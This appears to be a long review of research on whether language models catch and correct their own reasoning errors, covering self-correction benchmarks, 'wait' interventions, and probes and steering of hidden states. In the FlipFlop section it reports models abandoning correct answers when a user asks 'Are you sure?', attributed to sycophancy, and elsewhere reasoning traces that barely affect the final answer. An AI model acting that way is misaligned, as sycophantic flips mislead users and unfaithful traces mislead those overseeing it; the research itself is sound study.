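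|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 14.32% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three together | 7.6% | 2.57% | 16.44% |

The pooled accuracies in the bottom row are misleading because about 83 percent of the changes of course come from Rush Hour, which the model solves roughly once in 4,000 attempts. The 2.57 percent figure therefore mostly reflects puzzles that the model could not solve either way. Without Rush Hour, accuracy is about 15 percent for traces with a change of course and 28 percent for those without, which narrows the gap from sixfold to less than twofold. On crosswords, traces with a change of course were more accurate.

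### Why failing traces change course

Even the mathematics row does not show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when its first approach is already failing. Suppose that, in 100 traces on one problem, 60 start well and 40 make an early mistake. None of the 60 good starts changes course, and 54 of them reach the right answer. Of the 40 with a mistake, 30 carry on and fail, while 10 change course and 3 of those recover. Accuracy is then 30 percent for traces that change course and 60 percent for those that don't, even though no trace with an early mistake recovered without changing course.

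d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for difficulty with a regression that compares traces on the same problem and accounts for temperature, the setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The gap in mathematics fell from 18.4 to 8.3 percentage points. The advantage on crosswords fell from 10.5 points to 3.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These controls remove the effect of some problems being harder than others. They cannot remove the effect in the imaginary example, where all 100 traces concern the same problem and some have already gone wrong before the change of course. The prompt for mathematics also limited answers to 750 tokens, so a model that started over could run out of room.

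The training raised accuracy on mathematics modestly, from 31 to 35 percent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 61.6 to 66.4 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 40.2 to 48.4 percent in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These models are poor substitutes for a model like R1.

The published figures for R1 itself on the 500 mathematics problems conflict. The main text puts R1's rate of changing course at 0.00 to 0.25 percent, but the table it cites gives 4.70 to 5.17 percent. The higher figures are probably right, because the counts in that table match the 4.96 percent in the summary of results. On those numbers, R1 was right in 20.4 percent of traces where it changed course and 54.3 percent of those where it didn't.

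Both accuracies are strangely low. R1 scores 97.3 percent on the same benchmark, MATH-500, according to DeepSeek's report, as cited in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The most likely cause is the 750-token limit, if R1's prompt included it, because R1 normally writes far more than that. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether changing course helps R1 in ordinary use.

### Asking for a second look

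An experiment gives better evidence of causation than a comparison of traces. After each first attempt, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again with the same settings and an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Across 320,000 pairs of attempts at mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 32.2 percent on the first attempt to 40.6 percent on the second. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

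Dividing these counts by the numbers of wrong and right first answers gives the correction and corruption rates from Reitich's calculation. Those rates determine the first-attempt accuracy above which a second look lowers accuracy overall.

| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% | 51% |
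| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

On mathematics problems, the smallest model corrected wrong answers at the same rate as it changed right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama's initial accuracy was already above its break-even point, where corrections and new errors cancel out, so reviewing its answers lowered its accuracy.

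The gain may not come from finding errors at all. The second query gave the model a new token budget, which could explain some of the improvement, and the comparison was with the first attempt, not with a second query in neutral wording.

The second look helped most when the model was least certain, meaning it spread its probability more evenly over possible next tokens. In the most uncertain fifth of mathematics attempts, accuracy rose from 19.7 to 35.1 percent, compared with 35.9 to 41.8 percent in the rest. The uncertain attempts also had more wrong answers to correct. Once a regression controlled for the problem and whether the first answer was right, uncertainty had almost no effect in the full data, although it had a large effect in a smaller test with three other cues.

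The model's own changes of course were not useful even when its uncertainty was high. Among the most uncertain mathematics traces, those with a change of course were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one.

### After the first answer

The eight reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied rarely changed an answer once they had reached one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17 to 48 percent of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

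A gain of a few points in accuracy can still remove a large share of the remaining errors. Kang and colleagues tried stopping one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector found a candidate answer. This saved 29.9 percent of the tokens but raised the average error rate on five sets of mathematics problems from 15.3 to 19.1 percent. Letting the model continue therefore removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, the easiest set, continuing cut the error rate from 5.6 to 2.6 percent. These figures could overstate the benefit of continuing, because the detector sometimes makes mistakes and may stop a trace at a line that only looks like an answer.

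They also asked what models learn from examples of reflection. They cut long traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned two models on each version. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with six candidates per trace covered only half as many questions as the one with a single candidate. Training on the six-candidate version still gave about 4 points more accuracy. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for 0.3. One explanation they offer is that a trace with more reflection contains several ways of solving the same problem.

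In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces in which a wrong candidate was followed by a right one, from none to all. Even with thousands of these corrections to imitate, the models did not get better at correcting themselves. The chance that a trained model followed a wrong candidate with a right one stayed between 5 and 6 percent for Llama and around 4 percent for Qwen, with no upward trend.

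Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the two models tested before and after it. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. Checking may still have improved, because a check that corrects a step before the first answer counts towards that answer's accuracy.

### Before the first answer

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied those earlier checks. They split traces into short steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it used, checked or contradicted. Their reasoning models were QwQ-32B, GPT-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), so this is also the best evidence on large models. They caution that closed models might behave differently.

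Checks in the middle of a solution were about three times as common as checks of a finished answer (19.1 versus 6.1 per trace), and they had more effect. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the original step was correct in 64 percent of cases and the replacement in 84 percent. The replacements supported a correct final answer 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the originals.

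The 64 percent also means the models often objected to correct steps. Some of these steps were probably sound deductions from a wrong premise, because the language model that judged them saw only the step and the earlier steps linked to it. The comparison covers only cases where the models objected, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Language models also drew most of the links between steps, and their links agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, scoring 0.65 out of 1.

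About 80 percent of the errors had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6 percent contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14 percent contributed to a wrong one. Backtracking can therefore keep an error from affecting the answer even when no check has identified it.

The models' comments on their own work were also a rough guide to whether a step was correct. Steps that drew a positive comment, such as "looks good", were correct 78 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for steps that drew an uncertain comment and 46 percent for those that drew a negative one.

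Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, measured how often such checks find anything. They separated "rechecks" of an earlier result from "rethinks" that change the strategy, and reported that 85 to 95 percent of rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. This resembles Kang and colleagues' finding, but at these rates a long trace with 20 rechecks would still contain, on average, between one and three that did more than confirm.

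### Adding "wait" and taking it away

Other experiments change how often the model writes revision markers. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, without reinforcement learning. When the resulting model, s1-32B, was about to stop reasoning, a program could block the end of the trace and append "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted after the added "Wait" and found three.

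Adding "Wait" each time s1 tried to stop reasoning raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the exam's 30 problems. The gain was two problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and six out of 198 on graduate-level science questions. The benefit levelled off by the sixth addition, and preventing the model from stopping too many times could send it into repetitive loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the effect as inconsistent, with s1's performance rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth.

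The technique helped a model trained by reinforcement learning with a short length limit even less. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per trace and gave no reward to traces that hit the limit without an answer. They then allowed the model 64,000 tokens, removed its final answer and appended "Wait" up to four times. The model wrote roughly 2,600 more tokens, but its accuracy on AIME problems did not change. It gained 2.7 points on science questions and 5.0 on programming.

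More reasoning could have solved many of those AIME problems. When both models were allowed 64,000 tokens, the model from before this training used about 27,000 on average and scored 30 points higher than the trained version. The length limit during training had discouraged long traces, including any checking that needed the space, and adding an extra "Wait" did not restore that reasoning.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, stopped models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and a dozen similar words by making those tokens extremely improbable. QwQ-32B's traces on the 2025 AIME became 31 percent shorter, and its accuracy went from 66.7 to 68.0 percent. With 30 problems and five runs, that is two more correct attempts out of 150, so it is safest to conclude that accuracy barely changed.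 The accuracy of two other models trained with reinforcement learning also changed little on this exam.

Banning words such as "wait" did not stop the checking. In one example, Qwen3-32B solved an algebra problem under the ban, discarded a false root and tested the remaining solution in both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The ban seems to have removed mostly repetition, which fits Kou and colleagues' finding that many accurate models hardly write "wait".

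Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating the traces of larger ones, did worse, losing more than 5 points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 exam. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models depend on the words because they copied the structure of whole traces. But the smaller models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the comparison model had 32 billion, so size could explain part of the difference.

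### When the answer does not depend on the trace

A check can improve an answer only if the answer depends on what the model writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short. They kept the first k tokens of a trace, forced the model to answer and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had originally given. With T tokens in the full trace, the causal importance of reasoning is

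CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where the sum runs over every cutting point, and JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model would have given the same answer with the same confidence before writing anything, CIR is zero. If the answer becomes likely only near the end, for instance because a late check overturned a wrong result, CIR is high.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a correctness reward on 40 puzzles and problems. CIR fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. On the tasks where CIR ended lowest, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well, so any checks in the traces for those tasks contributed little to accuracy. CIR rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, which suggests that the reward makes a trace matter when the model cannot succeed without one.

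A low CIR can also occur when a model reaches its answer early and spends the rest of the trace confirming it, which matters for models that recheck a lot. Suppose the probability of the final answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at one point in the trace and stays there. CIR is about 0.18 if the jump comes halfway through, but about 0.04 if it comes after a tenth of the trace, even though the steps before the jump matter equally in both cases. The comparison with direct answers makes this an unlikely explanation for Yu and colleagues' lowest scores, but CIR alone could not rule it out.

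The problem could also be fixed by changing the training. A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces before reinforcement learning raised CIR. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it, with the same accuracy as ordinary RLVR.

### Which checks are worth making

Kang and colleagues found more reflection on easy problems than on difficult ones, and Long and colleagues found the highest share of reflective steps on MATH-500 rather than on harder benchmarks. This seems backwards, since easy problems leave few errors to correct. Yet continuing past the first answer roughly halved Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500. At that level of accuracy, its rate of correcting wrong answers must have been at least 17 times its rate of spoiling right ones. Frequent checking does little harm when a model almost never spoils a right answer, but the small models in the second-look experiment spoiled between 17 and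 62 percent of theirs.

Some checks can be removed without losing that benefit. Long and colleagues built a store of past rechecks, labeled by whether each had found an error. When a model begins a recheck, their system looks up similar cases, and if those almost always confirmed the result, it inserts a short text that steers the model onward. It doesn't interrupt changes of strategy. This cut token use by up to 20.3 percent while maintaining accuracy. Kang and colleagues instead predicted from the question alone whether to stop at the first candidate answer or the third, which cut token use by 24.5 percent but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The two results come from different tests, but they suggest that the kind of step being checked is a better guide to whether a check will be useful than the question as a whole.

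Checks help most in the middle of a solution, where repairing a step can still change all the steps that depend on it. A check that only confirms a step can still be useful, because correct steps should pass and it isn't known in advance which ones are correct. Such a check is wasted effort when the model has already derived the same result several times, or when the answer was settled before the trace began.

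## Can models correct their reasoning without outside feedback?

The mid-solution corrections that Lee and colleagues measured happened without any outside signal. But the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), had concluded that language models could not correct their reasoning this way. It called the ability intrinsic self-correction, meaning that a model finds and repairs its own error without being told there is one. The chatbots tested in the study predate reasoning models such as o1 and R1.

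### Answer, review, answer again

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in view. They repeated the review and the new answer in a second round. For two of the models, the default review prompt stated that the answer could be right or wrong, and then gave the instruction "Review the answer carefully and report any serious problems you find." For the other two, they mostly reused prompts from earlier studies that had reported gains.

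The questions came from three benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, CommonSenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 GSM8K, 1,221 CommonSenseQA and 100 HotpotQA questions. The other models were tested on 200 questions from each of the first two sets to save money.

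| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
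| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Every model finished with lower accuracy than it started with on every benchmark, but some of the losses are too small to mean much. After two reviews, GPT-4-Turbo got three fewer questions right out of 200 on GSM8K. Other losses were much larger. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by half after one review, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there look plausible enough that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7 percent of the time. When it changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than the reverse.

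The wording of the review prompt also mattered. When the prompt was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200 on each benchmark after two rounds. With the same prompt, Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0 to 41.5 percent on GSM8K. None of the three prompts tested on these two models raised accuracy. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to keep its original reasoning if the critique found no errors. This could prevent some needless changes, but not those caused by a mistaken critique.

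### How an answer key made revision look useful

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to how the studies decided when to stop revising. The earlier researchers compared each answer with the correct one and had the model revise only wrong answers, so a right answer could never become wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9 to 84.3 percent on GSM8K and from 75.8 to 89.7 percent on CommonSenseQA.

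Even random guessing can look like self-correction under this rule. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with five options each and gets 76 right. Revision stops on those 76 because they match the key. For each of the other 24, a program picks at random one of the four options not yet tried, and on average 6 picks are right. For the remaining 18, it picks one of the three options left, and on average 6 more are right. Accuracy rises from 76 to 88 percent, although the program never examines an answer. Without the key, the program would also replace the 76 right answers, and accuracy would fall to 6 percent after one round.

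CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing could account for most of GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. Guessing can't explain the gain on GSM8K, where a random number is almost never right. That gain shows that a new attempt sometimes succeeds where the first one failed, but the experiment used the answer key to choose which attempt to keep.

Huang and colleagues found two other hidden advantages in earlier comparisons. The first was extra attempts. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K after producing nine responses, but taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. The second was extra instructions. An earlier study had reported that revision raised the score on a writing task from 44 to 67 percent, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt. When the first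 prompt included the fuller description, the first attempt scored 81.8 percent and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

Planning problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can check a proposed solution exactly. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must receive different colours. In STRIPS planning, the solver must find a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken.

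Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's performance fell sharply when it criticised its own solutions, and improved significantly when a sound external program checked them. When they removed parts of the system, asking GPT-4 again whenever the program rejected a solution kept most of the benefit, so detailed criticism added little to a reliable verdict. A conventional program can check a graph colouring far more easily than it can find one, but GPT-4 did not get that advantage when it did the checking itself.

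### Finding an error and repairing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, human annotators marked the first mistake in each trace and agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

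Five models had to identify the first wrong step in a reasoning trace or say that there was none. The highest accuracy was 52.9 percent, which GPT-4 reached when it judged the steps one at a time. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, reached at most 24.7 percent. Accuracy on traces without mistakes fell when models were asked for more judgements, because each one was another chance to flag a correct step as wrong.

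For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, up to eight times if needed to get a different one, and continued from there. As a control, the team had it rewrite a random step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
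| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Given the location of a mistake, PaLM 2 fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as when it rewrote a random step. This supports the view that finding errors was a major obstacle, but the second half of the paper's title overstates how well models correct errors once they have the location. Between 56 and 82 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The location also revealed that a mistake existed, and PaLM 2 left traces without mistakes unchanged. It lost right answers only on traces that contained a mistake but had still reached the correct result.

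Tyen and colleagues also simulated mistake locations that were sometimes wrong. On most tasks, the gains from correction outweighed the losses once the location was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. GPT-4's best overall score at finding mistakes was below that range. However, the study deliberately used mostly wrong traces, and in a real set with more right answers, the locations would need to be right more often. With the true location, a model that started at 50 percent accuracy on the shuffled objects task would rise to 68.6 percent, but one that started at 99 percent would fall to 92.8 percent.

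### "Are you sure?"

A user's question can also prompt a model to review its answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

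All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones. But because its initial accuracy was about 88 percent, it would change about nine right answers and only three or four wrong ones per 100 questions. Its accuracy would fall even if every changed wrong answer became right.

The result measures deference as well as self-correction. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The second prompt adds disagreement but no information about the question. Laban and colleagues attribute the changes to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. The smaller drop after the neutral prompt is therefore the better guide to what a model does when it only rechecks its answer.

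### The same error in the user's message and the model's output

Ken Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to distinguish between a model lacking the knowledge to correct an error and failing to use that knowledge. The test puts the same wrong solution either in the user's message, which the model answers, or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model continues. Only the marker showing whose turn it is differs. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

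Let A_user be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer when the error is the user's, and A_own the share when the error is in its own output. Then

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well in both versions, and 1 if it never recovers from an error in its own output. It is negative if the model does better with its own errors. (If the model never succeeds in either place, Tsui sets it to 0.)

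Tsui used 286 trivial questions with answers such as 1 + 1 = 3, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 had added, and 448 harder mathematics problems with genuine mistakes by language models. Fourteen models without reasoning training, or with their reasoning mode turned off, had these average accuracies:

| Source of the error | In the user's message | In the model's output | In the model's output, followed by "Wait" |
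|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School arithmetic | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For school arithmetic, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79 percent. The average across all fourteen models and three sets was 64.5 percent. Two closed models also had a blind spot. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, recovered from nearly every trivial error in the user's message but only 43 percent of those in its own output.

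Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. This is the reduction in the gap between the two versions, not the share of errors the models fixed. On the harder mathematics, the models still failed about half the time with "Wait".

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Averaged across the three sets, they recovered from errors in their own output far more often than their non-reasoning counterparts, and adding "Wait" closed most of the gap.

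| Ordinary model or mode | Accuracy | With "Wait" | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (R1) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

In the Qwen3 rows, the same network, Qwen3-32B, recovered from 4.5 percent of the errors with reasoning turned off and 89.4 percent with it turned on, so missing knowledge doesn't explain most of its failures with reasoning off. But reasoning training doesn't always remove the blind spot. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces recovered from 91 percent of trivial errors in the user's message but only 46 percent of those in its own output.

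### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In four common fine-tuning datasets of conversations for ordinary models, the median example contained no correction markers such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Training on polished answers gives a model few examples of a mistake followed by its correction.

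To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0 percent. Over 98 percent of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved at correcting mathematical errors. It had therefore learned a habit of correcting errors more than any new mathematics. This agrees with evidence from Countdown and OLMo-3 that models can learn revision from examples before any reinforcement learning.

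Tsui also looked for the difference in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token, of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of the test, then subtracted that average while the model was processing an error in its own output. On school arithmetic, this raised Llama's recovery rate from 1.9 percent to as much as 31.4 percent, while a random change of the same size left it below 3 percent. The marker for the speaker's turn thus affects whether the model uses its existing knowledge. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

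Some of the blind spot could also reflect a simpler effect, a tendency to stop after a complete answer. In Tsui's example, the model's reply already contains a complete wrong answer, and the model ends its turn. When the same answer appears in the user's message, the model has to write a reply. "Wait" would then help by making it unnatural to stop after the answer.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a mathematical explanation of the self-correction blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They multiply matrices that describe how a small change in the network's state at one step affects the next. The product's spectral radius ρ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) indicates whether an error fades (ρ < 1) or persists (ρ ≥ 1). They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" works if its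 effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The threshold does not work in the cases the theory is meant to explain. When ρ is 1 or more, the expression is zero or negative, so any word would pass, and Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous there. They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. They also report an average blind spot of 64.5 percent before any intervention, but their figures for the four language models are 64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4 percent, which average about 36. The training-data explanation has much better support.

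### Errors the model made itself

Tsui's injected errors are easy to correct for a model that already knows how to solve the problem. A model may not notice its own errors, because the gap in knowledge that caused them may also keep it from seeing them. Tsui therefore took errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases.

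Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2 percent of the mistakes added to school arithmetic problems and presented in the user's message. It recovered from only 4.3 and 9.9 percent of its own mistakes in two sets of harder mathematics problems. The difference in difficulty explains some of the gap, but even without the hardest competition questions, the model recovered from only 12.4 percent of its own mistakes in one of the sets.

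The 4.3 to 10.8 percent are errors that the models could have corrected but did not. Lack of knowledge probably explains many of the other 89 to 96 percent, although Tsui points out that the test can't establish this. A model might also have detected an error without reaching the right answer, which the score would count as a failure. The 64.5 percent blind spot therefore doesn't estimate how many real mistakes a model could fix if it approached them differently. Removing the blind spot completely would have left most of these small models' own errors uncorrected.

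### What still holds for newer models

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that could correct itself would not give the right answer the first time. A reasoning model partly does so, because it corrects some errors in its trace before it answers. The remaining errors are those its own checks missed, so a second review could find little even if the model corrects itself well while it works.

Some models can now correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Qwen3-8B removed about a fifth of its errors by continuing to reason after its first candidate answer, and reasoning models recover from most errors that researchers insert into their output. Prompting models to review their answers also improved two Qwen models' performance on mathematics, but not a Llama model's.

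Models may still be poor judges of their own finished work. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a reasoning model with 560 billion parameters, states that even advanced models that produce good solutions "often struggle to reliably assess the correctness" of those solutions without a known answer. Meituan gives no figures for this, but considered the problem serious enough to add training in self-verification. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, both reasoning and non-reasoning, accuracy falls as self-correction gets longer beyond some point. Harder questions may cause both the length and the errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that longer self-correction reduces accuracy.

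The 2023 evidence is still cited as if it described current models. *AhaPro*, a test of sudden changes of approach published in November 2026, calls intrinsic self-correction unreliable. It cites Huang and colleagues, whose result concerned GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and adds no new measurement.

Tests of stronger models on other people's statements give some indirect evidence. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether scientific claims followed from clinical-trial reports, tables or charts. Ordinary false claims got one prominent detail wrong. The team also wrote false claims that got the most prominent part right but made a mistake elsewhere, often where the reader had to combine several facts. All eight closed models tested rejected a smaller share of these than of the ordinary false claims. On charts, GPT-5.4's rate of correct rejections fell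 from 92.5 to 87.7 percent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 87.3 to 60.6 percent.

Telling Gemini to check every part of a claim made it reject more false claims, but also more true ones. In signal detection terms, the instruction changed Gemini's criterion for rejecting claims more than its sensitivity to whether they were true. A model reviewing its own solution could similarly confirm the main calculation but miss a condition that the result violates. The experiment does not show that this happens, because the models judged claims they had not written.

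The 2023 conclusion still holds in a narrower form. A model's judgment of its own finished answer, without outside feedback, is not reliable enough to assume that revision will improve accuracy. GPT-4 started at 95.5 percent on GSM8K, so by Reitich's formula, the share of wrong answers it corrected had to be at least 21 times the share of right answers it made wrong to avoid a loss. A frontier model that starts higher needs a larger ratio, so it could judge its own work much better than GPT-4 did and still lose accuracy by revising answers to questions it finds easy.

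## What happens inside a model when it checks an answer?

Accuracy scores measure how well a check worked, but not what the network computed when the model wrote "wait" or "this works". With open models, researchers can record those computations and change them to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Heads, probes and steering

A language model's network is a stack of layers. For each token, it computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. After the last layer, the network turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

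Two kinds of component make these additions. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions and gives each position a weight that sets how much it contributes. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors, some of which make particular words more probable.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from hidden states. The most common kind computes

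p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the labels say whether an answer was right, p estimates the chance that a new answer is right. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher p than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high score proves that the hidden states contain information related to correctness. It doesn't prove that the network uses the information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies correctness, such as an easy question.

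Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv

The direction is often the average hidden state just before some behaviour minus the average elsewhere, and α sets the strength. Tsui steered the model by subtracting the difference between the user's errors and the model's own. If steering changes the behaviour, the direction can influence it. But a strong push may put the network into a state it never reaches by itself, so the result doesn't show that the model normally works this way. Researchers can also switch off a component, which is called ablation. If a behaviour then stops, it depended on that component, and possibly on others too.

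### The comparison in Countdown

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used all three methods on one small model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, using R1-Zero's recipe. Training made the traces so uniform that every attempt ended in either "(this works)" or "not" followed by the target. This let the team examine the hidden states just before each verdict.

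In one trace, the model had to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. Four of its attempts were:

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Target in the question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 28 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 28 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 28 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | 28 | this works |

The model reaches its verdict by comparing the result it just wrote with the target in the question, whether or not the arithmetic was right. In another trace, it had to make 46 from 3, 87 and 38. It tried 87 − 38 − 3, which is 46, but wrote 116 − 3 = 113. It correctly judged that 113 did not match 46, and so rejected a valid solution.

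Lee and colleagues traced this comparison from both ends of the network. In the late layers, they converted the hidden states into the nearest words. These included "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" after a successful attempt, and "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible" after a failed one. In most layers, probes predicted with over 90 percent accuracy which verdict the model was about to write.

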